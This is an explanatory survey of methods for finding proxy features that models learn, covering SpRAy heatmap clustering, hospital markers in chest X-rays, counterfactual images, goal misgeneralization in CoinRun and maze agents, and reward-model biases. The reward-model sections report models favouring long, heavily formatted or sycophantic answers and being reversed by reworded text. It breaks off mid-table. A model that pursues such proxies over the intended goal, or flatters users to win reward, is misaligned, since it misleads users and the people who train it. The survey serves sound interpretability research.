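A heatmap explains the output for a single picture, and not every picture contains the proxy feature. Someone who checked five randomly chosen horse photographs would have had about a one-in-three chance of seeing no copyright tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the heatmaps of a whole class into groups.

The investigator first makes a heatmap for every picture in the class and shrinks all the maps to the same small size. A computer then links each map to the ones most similar to it. If the classifier uses several distinct strategies, the maps should form several groups with few links between them. To estimate the number of groups, the computer describes the links in a matrix and calculates its eigenvalues, which reflect how the groups are connected. If the groups are well separated, the eigenvalues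 jump after the first few when sorted from smallest to largest, and the count of eigenvalues before the jump suggests the number of groups. The investigator then looks at pictures from each group to see what their maps have in common.

For the Fisher vector classifier, SpRAy found four groups of horse photographs. The heatmaps were brightest over the horse and rider in one group, and over wooden hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding in another. The photographs in the remaining two groups contained the tag, with upright pictures in one group and wide pictures in the other.

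SpRAy also exposed a fault in the neural network, which had seemed sound on the horse photographs. The network accepted only square pictures, so the researchers had padded the edges of the others. Around aeroplanes, the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as evidence for "aeroplane". The researchers had already examined heatmaps from all 20 classes by eye and missed this. They confirmed that the padding mattered by padding the pictures differently, which changed the network's output substantially.

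*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested SpRAy on networks with known proxies. In the simplest dataset, the network had to judge whether a small square was dark or bright. In one version, the background's brightness matched the correct answer in 98% of the pictures. The network trained on that version was right on 97.5% of validation pictures with the same correlation, but on only 51.1% of pictures without it.

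They then used SpRAy to sort the pictures by the proxy. It sorted them almost perfectly when the proxy was background brightness, but it failed completely on celebrity photographs in which gender was the proxy for blond hair. It also did poorly when the opacity of a watermark was the proxy for smiling. In one version of that dataset, SpRAy placed 30 pictures in one of the rare groups, but only 20% of them belonged there. In the other version, the researchers got no usable groups. SpRAy had found the copyright tag in 2019, but here every picture had a watermark in the same corner and only its opacity varied. The rare groups also had only 10 pictures each.

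In some of these failures, SpRAy may have found other features that the networks were using. It often grouped the blond hair pictures by background colour, and in the microscope slides it picked out a black bar that covered part of some images, all in one class. Delzer and Bender had no labels for these features and left open whether the networks used them, so they scored SpRAy only on finding the proxy they had in mind.

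### Hospital marks in chest X-rays

The first sign of trouble with chest X-ray classifiers was poor performance at hospitals that hadn't supplied their training data. *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs* (Zech and colleagues, 2018) describes a network trained on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Its AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from those two sources, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University's hospitals.

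Ordinary differences, such as in patients or equipment, could cause a fall like this. But about a third of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH X-rays, so anything that revealed an X-ray's source was a strong clue to the diagnosis. Ranking the X-rays by source alone would have given an AUC of 0.861. The researchers trained another network to identify the source, and it was right more than 99.9% of the time. Its heatmaps were especially bright in the corners, where technicians place a small metal token, although many other regions also contributed.

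To test whether the pneumonia network used this information, Zech and colleagues selected training X-rays so that pneumonia was equally common at both sources, and then so that it was ten times as common at one of them. With the tenfold difference, the AUC rose on new X-rays from the same two sources but not on X-rays from Indiana, so the extra accuracy must have come from something that distinguished the sources. Delzer and Bender say that the network relied on hospital-specific markers, but this experiment showed only that it used the source, not whether it recognised the source from the token or from something else.

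DeGrave, Janizek and Lee tested the influence of individual marks on X-rays in their 2021 paper, *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal*. Researchers had often taken X-rays of infected people from one collection and X-rays of uninfected people from another, so knowing which collection an X-ray came from was almost enough to tell whether the person was infected. Networks trained this way did nearly perfectly on new X-rays from the same collections and much worse on those from other hospitals. Gradient-based maps often highlighted text and markers near the edges. The three confirmed that the markers had an influence by moving them from one X-ray to another, which shifted the networks' outputs.

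Jouaiti and Ma describe a masking experiment by Haynes and colleagues in which covering the lungs didn't affect the performance of some COVID-19 classifiers. The lungs were therefore unnecessary, but these classifiers may still have used them when visible, as under the "either" rule.

Delzer and Bender reproduced the problem under controlled conditions with microscope slides from two hospitals, one of which produced pinker images than the other. In the training slides, the hospital matched the diagnosis 98% of the time. The network detected breast cancer with 99% accuracy on validation slides with the same correlation, but with 55.3% accuracy on test slides from the same hospitals without the correlation. New patients and equipment can't explain this fall, because the hospitals were the same.

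### Counterfactual images

A counterfactual image is a copy of a picture altered just enough to change the classifier's answer. If a network classifies a face as not smiling, the investigator computes a small change that makes the answer "smiling" and compares the two pictures. If the mouth has changed, the network may be using the right feature. If the mouth is the same but a watermark is darker, the network is probably using the watermark.

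The obvious way to make a counterfactual is to adjust the pixels along the gradient, raising the score for the other answer until the classifier's answer changes. This usually produces an adversarial example, a picture with faint noise that changes the classifier's answer but means nothing to a person. Newer methods make the changes through an image generator trained on similar pictures, which keeps the result realistic.

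Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE), one of these methods, takes its gradients from a surrogate model trained to copy the classifier but respond more smoothly to small changes. It tries to alter only one property at a time. When the investigator asks for another counterfactual of the same picture, SCE blocks the change it made before, so it has to find a different way to change the classifier's answer.

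Bender and colleagues applied SCE to networks with known proxies, and Delzer and Bender applied it to the hospital slides. The table compares the changes they illustrate with the groups SpRAy found on the same kinds of pictures.

| Target and proxy | Groups from SpRAy | Change made by SCE |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background brightness | nearly perfect | background |
| Smiling; watermark opacity | poor in one version, unusable in the other | watermark |
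| Blond hair; gender | unusable | makeup |
| Growth stage of an ovarian follicle; its size | mostly correct | size |
| Cancer; hospital colour | partly correct in one version, largely unusable in the other | colour in some, cells in others |

SCE did well here, but the papers show only a few pictures from each dataset, so we can't tell from them how often it finds the proxy. A label for a confounded feature can also be broader than the feature the detector learned. In the blond hair example, the researchers had labelled the proxy "gender", but the illustrated counterfactuals added or removed makeup, so the network may have been using makeup and not gender as a whole.

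A counterfactual is a picture altered to change the classifier's output, so it is good evidence that the alteration as a whole matters. It is weaker evidence about any one part of the alteration, because a generator trained on the same biased pictures as the classifier may change several properties together.

Bender and colleagues also used counterfactuals to correct the networks. A teacher looked at each altered picture and decided whether the target feature had really changed. If it hadn't, the researchers added the picture to the training set with its original label, so a frowning face with a dark watermark was still labelled as not smiling. They then retrained the network and measured its average accuracy over the four combinations of target and proxy. Accuracy rose from 51.1% to 94.5% on the squares and from 51.3% to 79.6% on smiling. After retraining, new counterfactuals changed the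 square itself in the first task and the facial expression in the second. In a separate test on squares, a teacher that answered at random reduced the network's accuracy to chance, so the improvement depended on the teacher's judgement, not just on the extra pictures.

The choice of image generator made a large difference. With ACE, an older method, accuracy was 79.4% on smiling but only 51.1% on the squares. Bender and colleagues say that some older methods favour features that occupy few pixels, so ACE may have found the small watermark and missed the large background.

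In Delzer and Bender's comparison of five correction methods, retraining on counterfactuals gave the highest average accuracy in six of nine cases. On one version of the hospital slides it gave no improvement, and the researchers couldn't work out why. Both of them also worked on the 2025 paper, and some of the figures are the same, so the comparison isn't an independent replication. It also gave the other four methods correct labels for the proxy, while the teacher for the counterfactuals was a network trained on data without the correlation. An investigator facing an unknown proxy would have neither the labels nor such a network, although a human teacher also improved the network in a test on squares.

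### Looking for an unknown feature

In most of these tests, the researchers knew what they were looking for. Delzer and Bender found that automatic clustering almost never produced usable groups, so they plotted the heatmaps as points and outlined groups by eye. They tried many settings and judged the results knowing what the proxy was. They doubt that someone without that knowledge could have reproduced even their successes.

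In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and colleagues planted a tag, a stripe or a blurred background in the training images of one class and checked that the models relied on it. They then compared explanations from these models with explanations from models trained without the planted feature. An important comparison used images without the feature, because someone who doesn't suspect a tag has no reason to test images with tags. If both models' explanations look alike on those images, they don't warn that person that one model relies on the tag.

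In tests, three methods failed to reliably reveal a planted feature to someone who didn't already know about it: attribution maps, measures of a model's sensitivity to concepts chosen by people, and rankings of the training images that most influenced an output. A blurred background was especially hard to detect, perhaps because it has no definite location for a map to highlight. Attribution maps also gave false alarms, suggesting that models relied on a planted feature when they didn't.

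Investigators can sometimes find a feature nobody suspected, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the blue padding around the aeroplanes. They hadn't planted it, and they found it only after sorting the heatmaps by computer. But a real dataset doesn't come with a list of the proxies a network has learned from it, so nobody can say how many others the same search missed.

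## The CoinRun agent: a coin, a wall or moving right

CoinRun is a simple video game that researchers use to study reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from reward which actions to take. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies, spinning saws and lava pits to reach a coin. Each level has a new computer-generated layout, but the coin is always at the far right, next to a wall. An agent could therefore earn its reward by steering towards the coin, steering towards the wall, or moving right and ignoring both.

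Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 of these levels. Collecting the coin earned 10 points and ended the level, and nothing else earned points. The agents saw only the picture on the screen.

### Moving the coin

The researchers then placed the coin at random in new levels, always somewhere the agent could reach. The agent still avoided the hazards, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. It collected some coins, possibly by accident, so the researchers estimated how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. The agent collected visible coins more often than that, so the coin may have slightly influenced where the agent went.

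When the coin was away from its usual place in just 2% of the training levels, agents were much less likely to run past it in the test, and moving it in more levels helped further. An agent that only moves right loses its reward whenever it misses one of the moved coins, so training no longer favours moving right as much as going for the coin.

However, the exceptions only help if the agent loses reward by ignoring them. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent went to the corner anyway. They then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner, and the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. An agent that heads for the corner still does well if the cheese is only a few squares away.

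### Low reward from a capable agent

An agent that misses the coin may just be incompetent. It could get stuck or run into a saw. Its failure counts as goal misgeneralization only if it has kept its skills and is pursuing the wrong goal. To tell whether it is pursuing a goal at all, Langosco and colleagues compare two probabilities for the agent's path, τ:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × p(R), summed over possible goals R

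p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × p(d), summed over possible devices d

A device is a fixed rule that links what is in view to an action, without reference to a goal. p_agent is a sum over possible goals, where each term is the probability that a goal would produce the path, multiplied by how plausible that goal was beforehand. p_device is the same sum over possible devices. An agent shows goal misgeneralization if its reward is low and p_agent is higher than p_device on average.

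The researchers tested this on paths in a small grid. When a path led efficiently to the goal's old position, the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that it came from an agent. When a path wandered at random until it met a memorised route, the probability was 0.067. They generated the paths by rule, so the results show that the definition separates clear cases, but not that it would classify a trained network correctly. The calculation also quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

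A more practical approach is to score the agent on the suspected proxy. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) does this in levels where the proxy and the intended goal differ. If an agent scores poorly on the goal but well on the proxy, it hasn't lost its skills. The method requires a good guess about the proxy, which can be hard to define. In the game Keys and Chests, an agent earns reward only by opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent where keys were scarce and tested it where they were plentiful. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, and sometimes tried to reach the keys displayed in its inventory. The 2025 paper uses the number of keys carried as a rough measure of this proxy.

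### A probe for each pair of explanations

Moving the coin can distinguish an agent that seeks the coin from one that seeks the wall or just moves right, but either of the last two would run to the end. To separate them, Langosco and colleagues made an end wall that the agent could walk through.

| Test level | Steering towards the coin | Steering towards the wall | Moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
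| Coin at the end, solid wall | goes to the end | goes to the end | goes to the end |
| Coin elsewhere, solid wall | goes to the coin | goes to the end | goes to the end |
| Wall the agent can walk through | goes to the coin | stays at the wall or comes back to it | goes through the wall |

The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time. This rules out steering towards the wall and staying there. A more complicated rule could still fit, such as heading for any wall ahead and otherwise moving right. Langosco and colleagues accept that other objectives might explain the behaviour in their experiments.

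### A proxy that is not in the picture

"Move right" is a pattern of action, and no single feature of the input corresponds to it. An investigator who covered the picture piece by piece would find the saws and enemies that make the agent jump, but might never find anything that makes it go right. A network can also favour an action without using the picture. Its last layer usually adds a constant to each action's score, and a large constant for "right" would favour that action even on a blank screen. This agent may not have worked that way, but a search confined to the input would miss such a proxy.

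One alternative is to read the policy, the rule that chooses the actions, if it is small enough. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy was a decision tree, a series of simple tests leading to an action. The agent reliably reached its goal in a level containing lava, but the tree showed that it had only learned to keep an empty space on its left, which made it follow the wall, and to avoid stepping into lava. The researchers therefore knew to probe the agent with levels that had the goal and lava in other places, and it got stuck. Networks with millions of weights are much harder to read.

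### Why the policy and the value estimate can differ

Each CoinRun agent was an actor-critic network with two outputs. The policy gives a probability for each action, and the value estimate predicts how much reward is still to come. During training, an action becomes more likely if it turns out better than the value estimate predicted. After training, only the policy chooses actions, so the value estimate could depend on a different proxy than the policy does without this showing in the agent's play.

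Langosco and colleagues compared the agent's value estimate on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. In a typical run with the permeable wall, the estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall. The agent kept going right anyway, so its policy and its value estimate depended on different things.

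A likely reason is that the two outputs need different information. In the training levels, moving right is nearly always a good choice, whether or not the agent can see the end wall. But this doesn't help predict how soon the reward will come, while seeing the wall does. The same reward can therefore strengthen a different proxy in each output.

In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. The right action depends only on whether the current part is defective, but predicting the total reward also requires the number of parts left. They then trained agents on 16 games, using either one shared network or separate networks for the policy and the value estimate. Compared with the shared network, the separate value network held 35%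 more information about which level the agent was in, and the separate policy network held 20% less. The policy network held 23% more information about which action the agent had just taken, and the value network held 48% less.

In Langosco and colleagues' agents, the policy and the value estimate shared most of one network, so this is only indirect evidence about those agents. However, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the two may favour different features even in a shared network.

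An explanation of the value estimate can therefore be a poor predictor of behaviour. When Langosco and colleagues made gradient maps of the value estimate, the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. Someone might have concluded from these maps that the agent was trying to reach the wall, although the agent would have run straight through the wall.

### Yellow things and diagonal lines

In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in random places, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those in which it had to cross the line to get there. It seemed to have learned the colour of the goal rather than its shape.

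In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Ramanauskas and Şimşek identified a flaw in this test. The program shrank each picture before the agent saw it, which made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time, so the agent may sometimes have chosen the gem because it couldn't see the line. They built a simpler maze in which both objects stayed visible and trained 100 agents, varying only the random seed, which set each network's starting weights and its training levels. Most agents still strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, so the difference in visibility doesn't fully explain the preference.

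But when Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line over the yellow gem. A network receives a colour picture as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow is bright in both the red and green grids. They suggest that agents that had learned to find the yellow line mainly through the green grid preferred the green line, while those that used the red grid preferred the gem. In further tests on black backgrounds, agents' preferences between green and red lines accounted for 56% of the variation in their preferences between the yellow gem and the red line. So "colour" is too broad a name for what many of these agents had learned. One agent preferred both lines to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape.

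Repeating the same training can produce an agent with a different preference, and some preferences are rare. The researchers trained 512 agents to reach a white line, and only one highly capable agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Testing just one agent would be very unlikely to reveal this preference.

Researchers have since tried to predict such preferences from an agent's training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 agents to find objects such as red crosses and black rings in mazes. They trained some agents on one goal and others on two in succession. Each agent then chose between the objects in 276 pairs. Its choices were fairly consistent. When Brown and Young scored each object using some of the choices, the scores correctly predicted the preferred object in about 90% of the remaining pairs.

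Shape usually influenced these agents more than colour did, contrary to the earlier maze result. Larger pictures and different objects may have made shape easier to learn, but the experiments don't establish the reason. Agents also continued to favour features of their first goal after training on a second.

Brown and Young model this with a rule much like the simple learning rule described earlier. The values of an object's features add up, and learning stops once the total reaches a fixed level. Suppose that level is 4, and all features start at 0 and are equally easy to learn. Training on a red cross gives "red" and "cross" a value of 2 each. A black cross then already has a total value of 2, so training on it adds only 1 each to "black" and "cross". "Black" ends up with half the value it would have had without the earlier training, and "red" stays at 2.

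In the full model, some features are easier to learn than others, and training on one can change the value of another. The model predicted the preferences of agents trained on two goals even when Brown and Young had fitted it only to agents trained on one. But a version that ignored the order of training did nearly as well, and the model can't represent a preference for a combination of features beyond the sum of the preferences for each one. Brown and Young also used only one random seed for each training sequence, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the seed alone can change an agent's preference.

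### Inside a CoinRun network

*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) analysed a CoinRun network two years before Langosco and colleagues published their paper. The network completed about 199 of every 200 ordinary levels. Its value estimate was roughly the probability that it would collect the coin.

The researchers used integrated gradients to divide the value estimate among the units of a layer partway through the network. They then grouped the units into a few features and labelled each feature by looking at the parts of game pictures that activated it most. They found features for coins, saws and enemies moving left, among others. Coins usually raised the value estimate, and hazards usually lowered it. The researchers could also explain some errors this way. For example, the estimate once jumped from 95% to 98% because the network responded to a yellow-brown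 shape in the background as if it were a coin.

To test their labels, the researchers edited the network's weights to stop a chosen feature from reaching later layers. They ran each version of the network on 10,000 levels and counted the failures caused by each hazard.

| Network | Saws | Enemies moving left | Enemies moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Saw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
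| Feature for enemies moving left removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |

The edits mostly affected the intended hazards, and the rise for enemies moving right may have occurred because enemies can turn round. These results are good evidence that the network used these features to choose its actions. But when the researchers made the saws invisible to the original network, it failed because of them in 32.2% of levels, so the edited network must have had other ways of detecting saws.

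Hilton and colleagues also proposed that interpretable features tend to arise only when the training levels are varied enough, because otherwise a network can succeed by memorising details. To test this, they trained networks on between 100 and 100,000 levels, and two researchers judged whether the features made sense. The judges found an average of 20% of features interpretable in networks trained on 100 levels and 84% in networks trained on 100,000. They could sometimes guess how many levels a network had trained on, and they stopped judging once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues still considered the hypothesis "highly unproven".

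### What the coin feature could have predicted

The team that had moved the coin in its own experiments did the same with Hilton and colleagues' published network. The network ran to the end of the level and collected the coin only by accident. Someone who knew only that it had a coin feature, and that coins raised its value estimate, could easily have concluded that it was pursuing the coin.

In their analysis, Hilton and colleagues cautioned that a coin and a long wall both appear at the end of every level. If the correct value estimate is 2 percentage points higher there, the network could add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall, and its estimates would be equally good in training. A map that gives the coin a positive value therefore can't show what the estimate would be for a coin by itself, let alone where the agent would go.

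The edits came closer to testing behaviour, but the researchers removed only hazard features. If the agent had still completed its levels without the coin feature, that would have been evidence that it didn't need the feature, but the network might still have detected coins in another way, as it apparently did with saws. Testing whether a coin could attract the agent by itself required moving the coin away from its usual place.

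The hypothesis about variety also gave a reason to test whether the agent was following the coin. The layout of the levels varied, but the coin was always at the end, so training did little to make the network treat the coin separately from its surroundings. Nobody could have predicted from the hypothesis, though, whether the agent would follow the coin, the wall or neither.

### Finding the cheese inside the maze agent

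Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked for goals inside one of Langosco and colleagues' maze networks, which had trained with the cheese anywhere in a five-by-five block of squares in the top right corner. In about 5,000 test mazes where the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time, so it wasn't simply heading for the corner. Three distances, including how far the cheese was from the point where the paths divided, predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese, so what it pursued evidently depended partly on the maze.

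The researchers then examined a layer with 128 channels, each a grid of activity that roughly maps onto the maze. In 11 channels, the activity followed the cheese when they moved it. To check whether the agent used this information, they replaced the activity in these channels with activity from another maze. At the point where the agent had to choose, its most likely action changed in 40% of 200 mazes if the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% if it was in the same place. Raising just one of the layer's 32,768 values often sent the agent towards the corresponding part of the maze. Moving the actual cheese worked better, so other parts of the network must have tracked the cheese too.

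The 11 channels represent the cheese, which is the intended target. The researchers didn't identify similar channels for the corner, possibly because they found the cheese channels by moving the cheese and seeing where the activity changed, and the corner is always in the same place.

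## Reward models: which properties of a text earn a high score

A reward model is a language model that outputs a numerical score for an answer to a question. The score is meant to measure how good people would judge the answer to be. Developers use these scores to train chatbots in a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People can't judge every answer a chatbot produces during training, so they judge a limited number, and a reward model trained on their judgements scores the rest.

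An investigator can give a reward model any text and see its score immediately, but it is hard to change only one property of a text at a time. Lapuschkin and colleagues could remove a copyright tag from a photograph without altering the horse, but lengthening an answer requires adding words, which also have a meaning and a style.

### Learning from pairs of answers

The training data are questions with two answers each, one of which a person preferred. Most reward models learn from them through the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the scores of two answers, r_A and r_B, into the probability that a person would prefer A:

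P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If two answers to a question have equal scores, the model predicts a 50% chance that a person will prefer either one. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Since only the difference between the two scores matters, adding ten points to both doesn't change the prediction, so scores for answers to different questions are not directly comparable.

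To see how length can become a proxy for quality, suppose that a model's score is q × quality + l × length. After each pair, training by gradient descent changes the two weights as follows:

change in q = a × (1 − P) × (quality of the chosen answer − quality of the other)

change in l = a × (1 − P) × (length of the chosen answer − length of the other)

Here a sets the speed of learning and P is the probability the model gave to the person's choice, so 1 − P corresponds to surprise in the simple learning rule described earlier. If the chosen answer is one unit better and two units longer, length gains twice as much weight as quality. Pairs in which the person chose the shorter answer reduce the weight on length. But a real reward model has no ready-made measure of quality, and length is much easier to detect.

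Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, argue that correlations of this kind cause reward models to give high scores to long or heavily formatted answers. They assume that true quality depends only on attributes such as accuracy and relevance, and that length is merely correlated with them. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, also attribute sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) to such correlations.

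*Causal Reward Adjustment* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025) suggests that part of the problem lies in the labels, because annotators give higher marks to certain styles whether or not the content is correct. If so, a reward model that favours those styles has accurately learned what its annotators chose, and testing it on more of their choices would not expose the fault. The paper studies models that score each step of a mathematical solution. One such model gave 0.973 out of 1 to a step stating that x is at least 5 and at most −5, which is impossible. The score shows that the model missed the contradiction, but it does not show which feature of the step led to the high score.

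### Changing one property of an answer

The easiest test for a property such as length is to compare the average scores of existing long and short answers. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, explain why this kind of comparison can mislead. Suppose the negative reviews in a collection contain more typos than the positive ones. A reward model that ignores sentiment but penalizes typos will then score the negative reviews lower and appear to respond to sentiment.

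A better test uses pairs written to differ in one property. Nadaf (2026) used *reward-lens*, a software library for examining reward models, to run a few such pairs on two widely used models, Skywork and ArmoRM. Skywork gave the more confident versions lower scores (an effect size of −2.08), while ArmoRM gave them higher scores (2.40). These effect sizes, calculated as the difference in scores divided by their spread, would be very large, but each came from only two pairs. For sycophancy, two pairs produced an effect size of −11.92 on ArmoRM, probably because two scores happened to be close together, which made the spread tiny. Nadaf treats the results as a rough guide and recommends much larger sets of pairs.

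Writing thousands of pairs by hand is slow, so researchers ask a language model to rewrite existing answers, with an instruction such as "make this shorter and change nothing else". The rewriter rarely changes only the length. It also corrects typing errors, tidies the formatting and evens out the tone. Shortening an answer also means removing content, perhaps an example or a warning, and lengthening one means adding some. The change in score then reflects all these edits together.

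### Rewriting twice

Reber and colleagues correct for the unwanted changes by rewriting each answer a second time, back to its original state, and comparing the two rewrites. Both versions have been through the rewriter, so both should contain the unwanted changes it tends to make.

Suppose a reward model starts at 3 points, adds 1 for a long answer and subtracts 0.5 for typing errors. The rewriter always corrects the errors.

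| Version | Length | Typing errors | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | long | yes | 3.5 |
| First rewrite | short | no | 3.0 |
| Second rewrite | long | no | 4.0 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives a length effect of 0.5, half the true value, because correcting errors in the text offsets part of the score lost by shortening it. Comparing the two rewrites gives the true value of 1.0. If the original had been short, comparing it with a single rewrite would have given 1.5, while comparing two rewrites would still have given 1.0. The single-rewrite estimates average out to the true value only if the collection happens to balance long and short originals.

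The method, called RATE, averages such differences over many answers. The effect can be estimated separately for answers that started long and answers that started short, because padding a short answer and trimming a long one need not have equal and opposite effects. To demonstrate the problem on real data, Reber and colleagues rewrote answers to reverse their sentiment and then rewrote them back. If only sentiment had changed, ArmoRM's scores should have returned to their original distribution, but they did not.

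Reber and colleagues prove that the averages are correct if the rewriter's unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and if those changes raise or lower the score by the same amount whether or not the answer has the property under test. Both assumptions can fail. In one of their examples, a reviewer gave a film "a 2 instead of a 1" and called it the worst. The rewriter, GPT-4o, changed "worst" to "best" but kept the mark of 2, so the positive version contradicts itself. Changing "best" back to "worst" would remove the contradiction, so only one of the two rewrites would contain it, and its effect on the score would not cancel.

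Length is especially hard to isolate. If the rewriter always lengthens answers by adding examples, the two rewrites differ in examples as well as length, and RATE counts the reward for examples as a reward for length. Reber and colleagues accept that the wording of the instruction partly defines the property. An investigator could therefore run the test with two instructions, one asking for more detail and the other for the same points in more words. If the score rises only with the first, it would be a mistake to call the feature "length".

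Another way around the problem is to keep the answers and change the question. Srivastava and colleagues pair two answers with an unrelated question and train their reward model to treat them as tied. The same pairs could also be used to test a reward model. If it scores one of the two irrelevant answers much higher, it must be responding to something other than how well they answer the question.

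### Scoring every token

All these tests start from a property that somebody has thought of. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) avoided this by having each of ten reward models score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a unit of text that a language model processes, usually a word or part of one. The models built on Llama 3 have about 128,000 tokens and those built on Gemma about 256,000.

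In the smallest model, which has two billion parameters, the highest-scoring answer was "LOVE", with 4.56 points. Lowercase "love" scored 4.34 or 4.31, depending on whether a space came before it, so capitals and spacing affected the score a little. The words near the bottom included "massacres" and "ransomware", as one would hope, but also "pathologist", which few people would have thought to test. It scored −9.25, almost the same as "killers" at −9.31.

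The ten models tended to score common tokens too high. They also gave low scores to words for groups of people, including "Jews" and "homosexuals". Christian and colleagues suggest that these low scores may be a side effect of training models to avoid harm. If such words often appear in hateful texts that annotators rejected, the models could learn to treat the words themselves as a sign of harm.

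The rankings differed a lot between models, even between some from the same developer, so a bias found in one may be absent from another. They also depended on the question. With a positive question, the models distinguished more finely among positive words than among negative ones, and the reverse was true for a negative question.

The search covers every one-token answer to a single question. It can't show whether longer answers score higher, and a word that scores badly alone may score quite differently in a sentence. Searching all longer answers isn't practical, because a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows more than 16 billion two-token answers. For longer answers, Christian and colleagues used gradients to choose promising replacements for one token at a time, but this method isn't guaranteed to find the highest and lowest scores.

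### Searching for a change that reverses the ranking

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes an automated search that starts with two realistic answers the reward model has ranked correctly. The search calculates how strongly a small change to each token would affect the score and picks the most influential positions in both answers. GPT-4o then rewords the answers at those positions, trying to keep the meaning. The search repeats these steps on the new text until the reward model ranks the worse answer higher.

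A reversal counts as a fault only if people would still prefer the original winner. In one example, a user says drinking makes them feel better. The better answer originally began, "Sounds like alcohol is something you use to calm down", and was reworded to begin, "Wow, it seems like alcohol is your go-to for unwinding". The advice that follows is much the same, but the new opening is more flippant, so a person might reasonably mark it down.

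The same doubt applies to a simpler test in the paper. It adds a warning to the better answer that the answer may be harmful or misleading, and adds a sentence to the worse one calling it helpful and safe. If the ranking reverses, the model may be treating these added sentences as evidence of quality. But a false warning also makes an answer worse, so the lower score could be deserved.

A search that continues until it succeeds shows that a damaging change exists, but it doesn't measure how often such changes would appear in the model's inputs. Comparing the successful changes across many pairs would help identify the feature behind them. If most of them made the better answer more casual, for instance, the investigator could then test casualness on new pairs that the search had not selected.

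### Dividing a score among features

If a reward model's weights are public, an investigator can also examine its internal activity. At each layer, this activity is a list of numbers (4,096 in Skywork). A single number seldom has a clear meaning because networks appear to store many overlapping features in the same numbers, which researchers call superposition.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites this activity, h, as a sum of many directions, few of them active at once. Its encoder calculates an activation for every feature. In one common design it then keeps only the largest few and sets the rest to zero. Its decoder multiplies each remaining activation, f, by that feature's direction, d, and adds up the results:

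h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M + constant

Training adjusts the encoder and the directions to bring this sum as close as possible to h. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses 16 times as many features as there are numbers in h. If h has 4,096 numbers, that makes 65,536 features, of which the paper's settings allow at most 192 to be active at once. The autoencoder doesn't name the features, so a person or another language model has to read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and guess what they have in common.

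The last step of a typical reward model is simple. It multiplies each number in the final activity by a fixed weight and adds up the products. The list of weights, w, is the reward direction, and the calculation is a dot product:

r = w · h + constant

Replacing h with the autoencoder's sum gives:

r ≈ f₁(w · d₁) + f₂(w · d₂) + … + f_M(w · d_M) + constant

Each feature's direct contribution to the score is its activation times the dot product of its direction with the reward direction. The dot product is the same for every text, so only the activation has to be measured for each new text.

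Suppose the activity has two numbers and the reward direction is (3, 4). The autoencoder has found three features, and the constants are zero.

| Feature | Direction | Points per unit | Answer A: activation | Answer A: points | Answer B: activation | Answer B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | (0, 1) | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Long | (1, 0) | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 6 |
| About cooking | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
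| Total | | | | 5.5 | | 8 |

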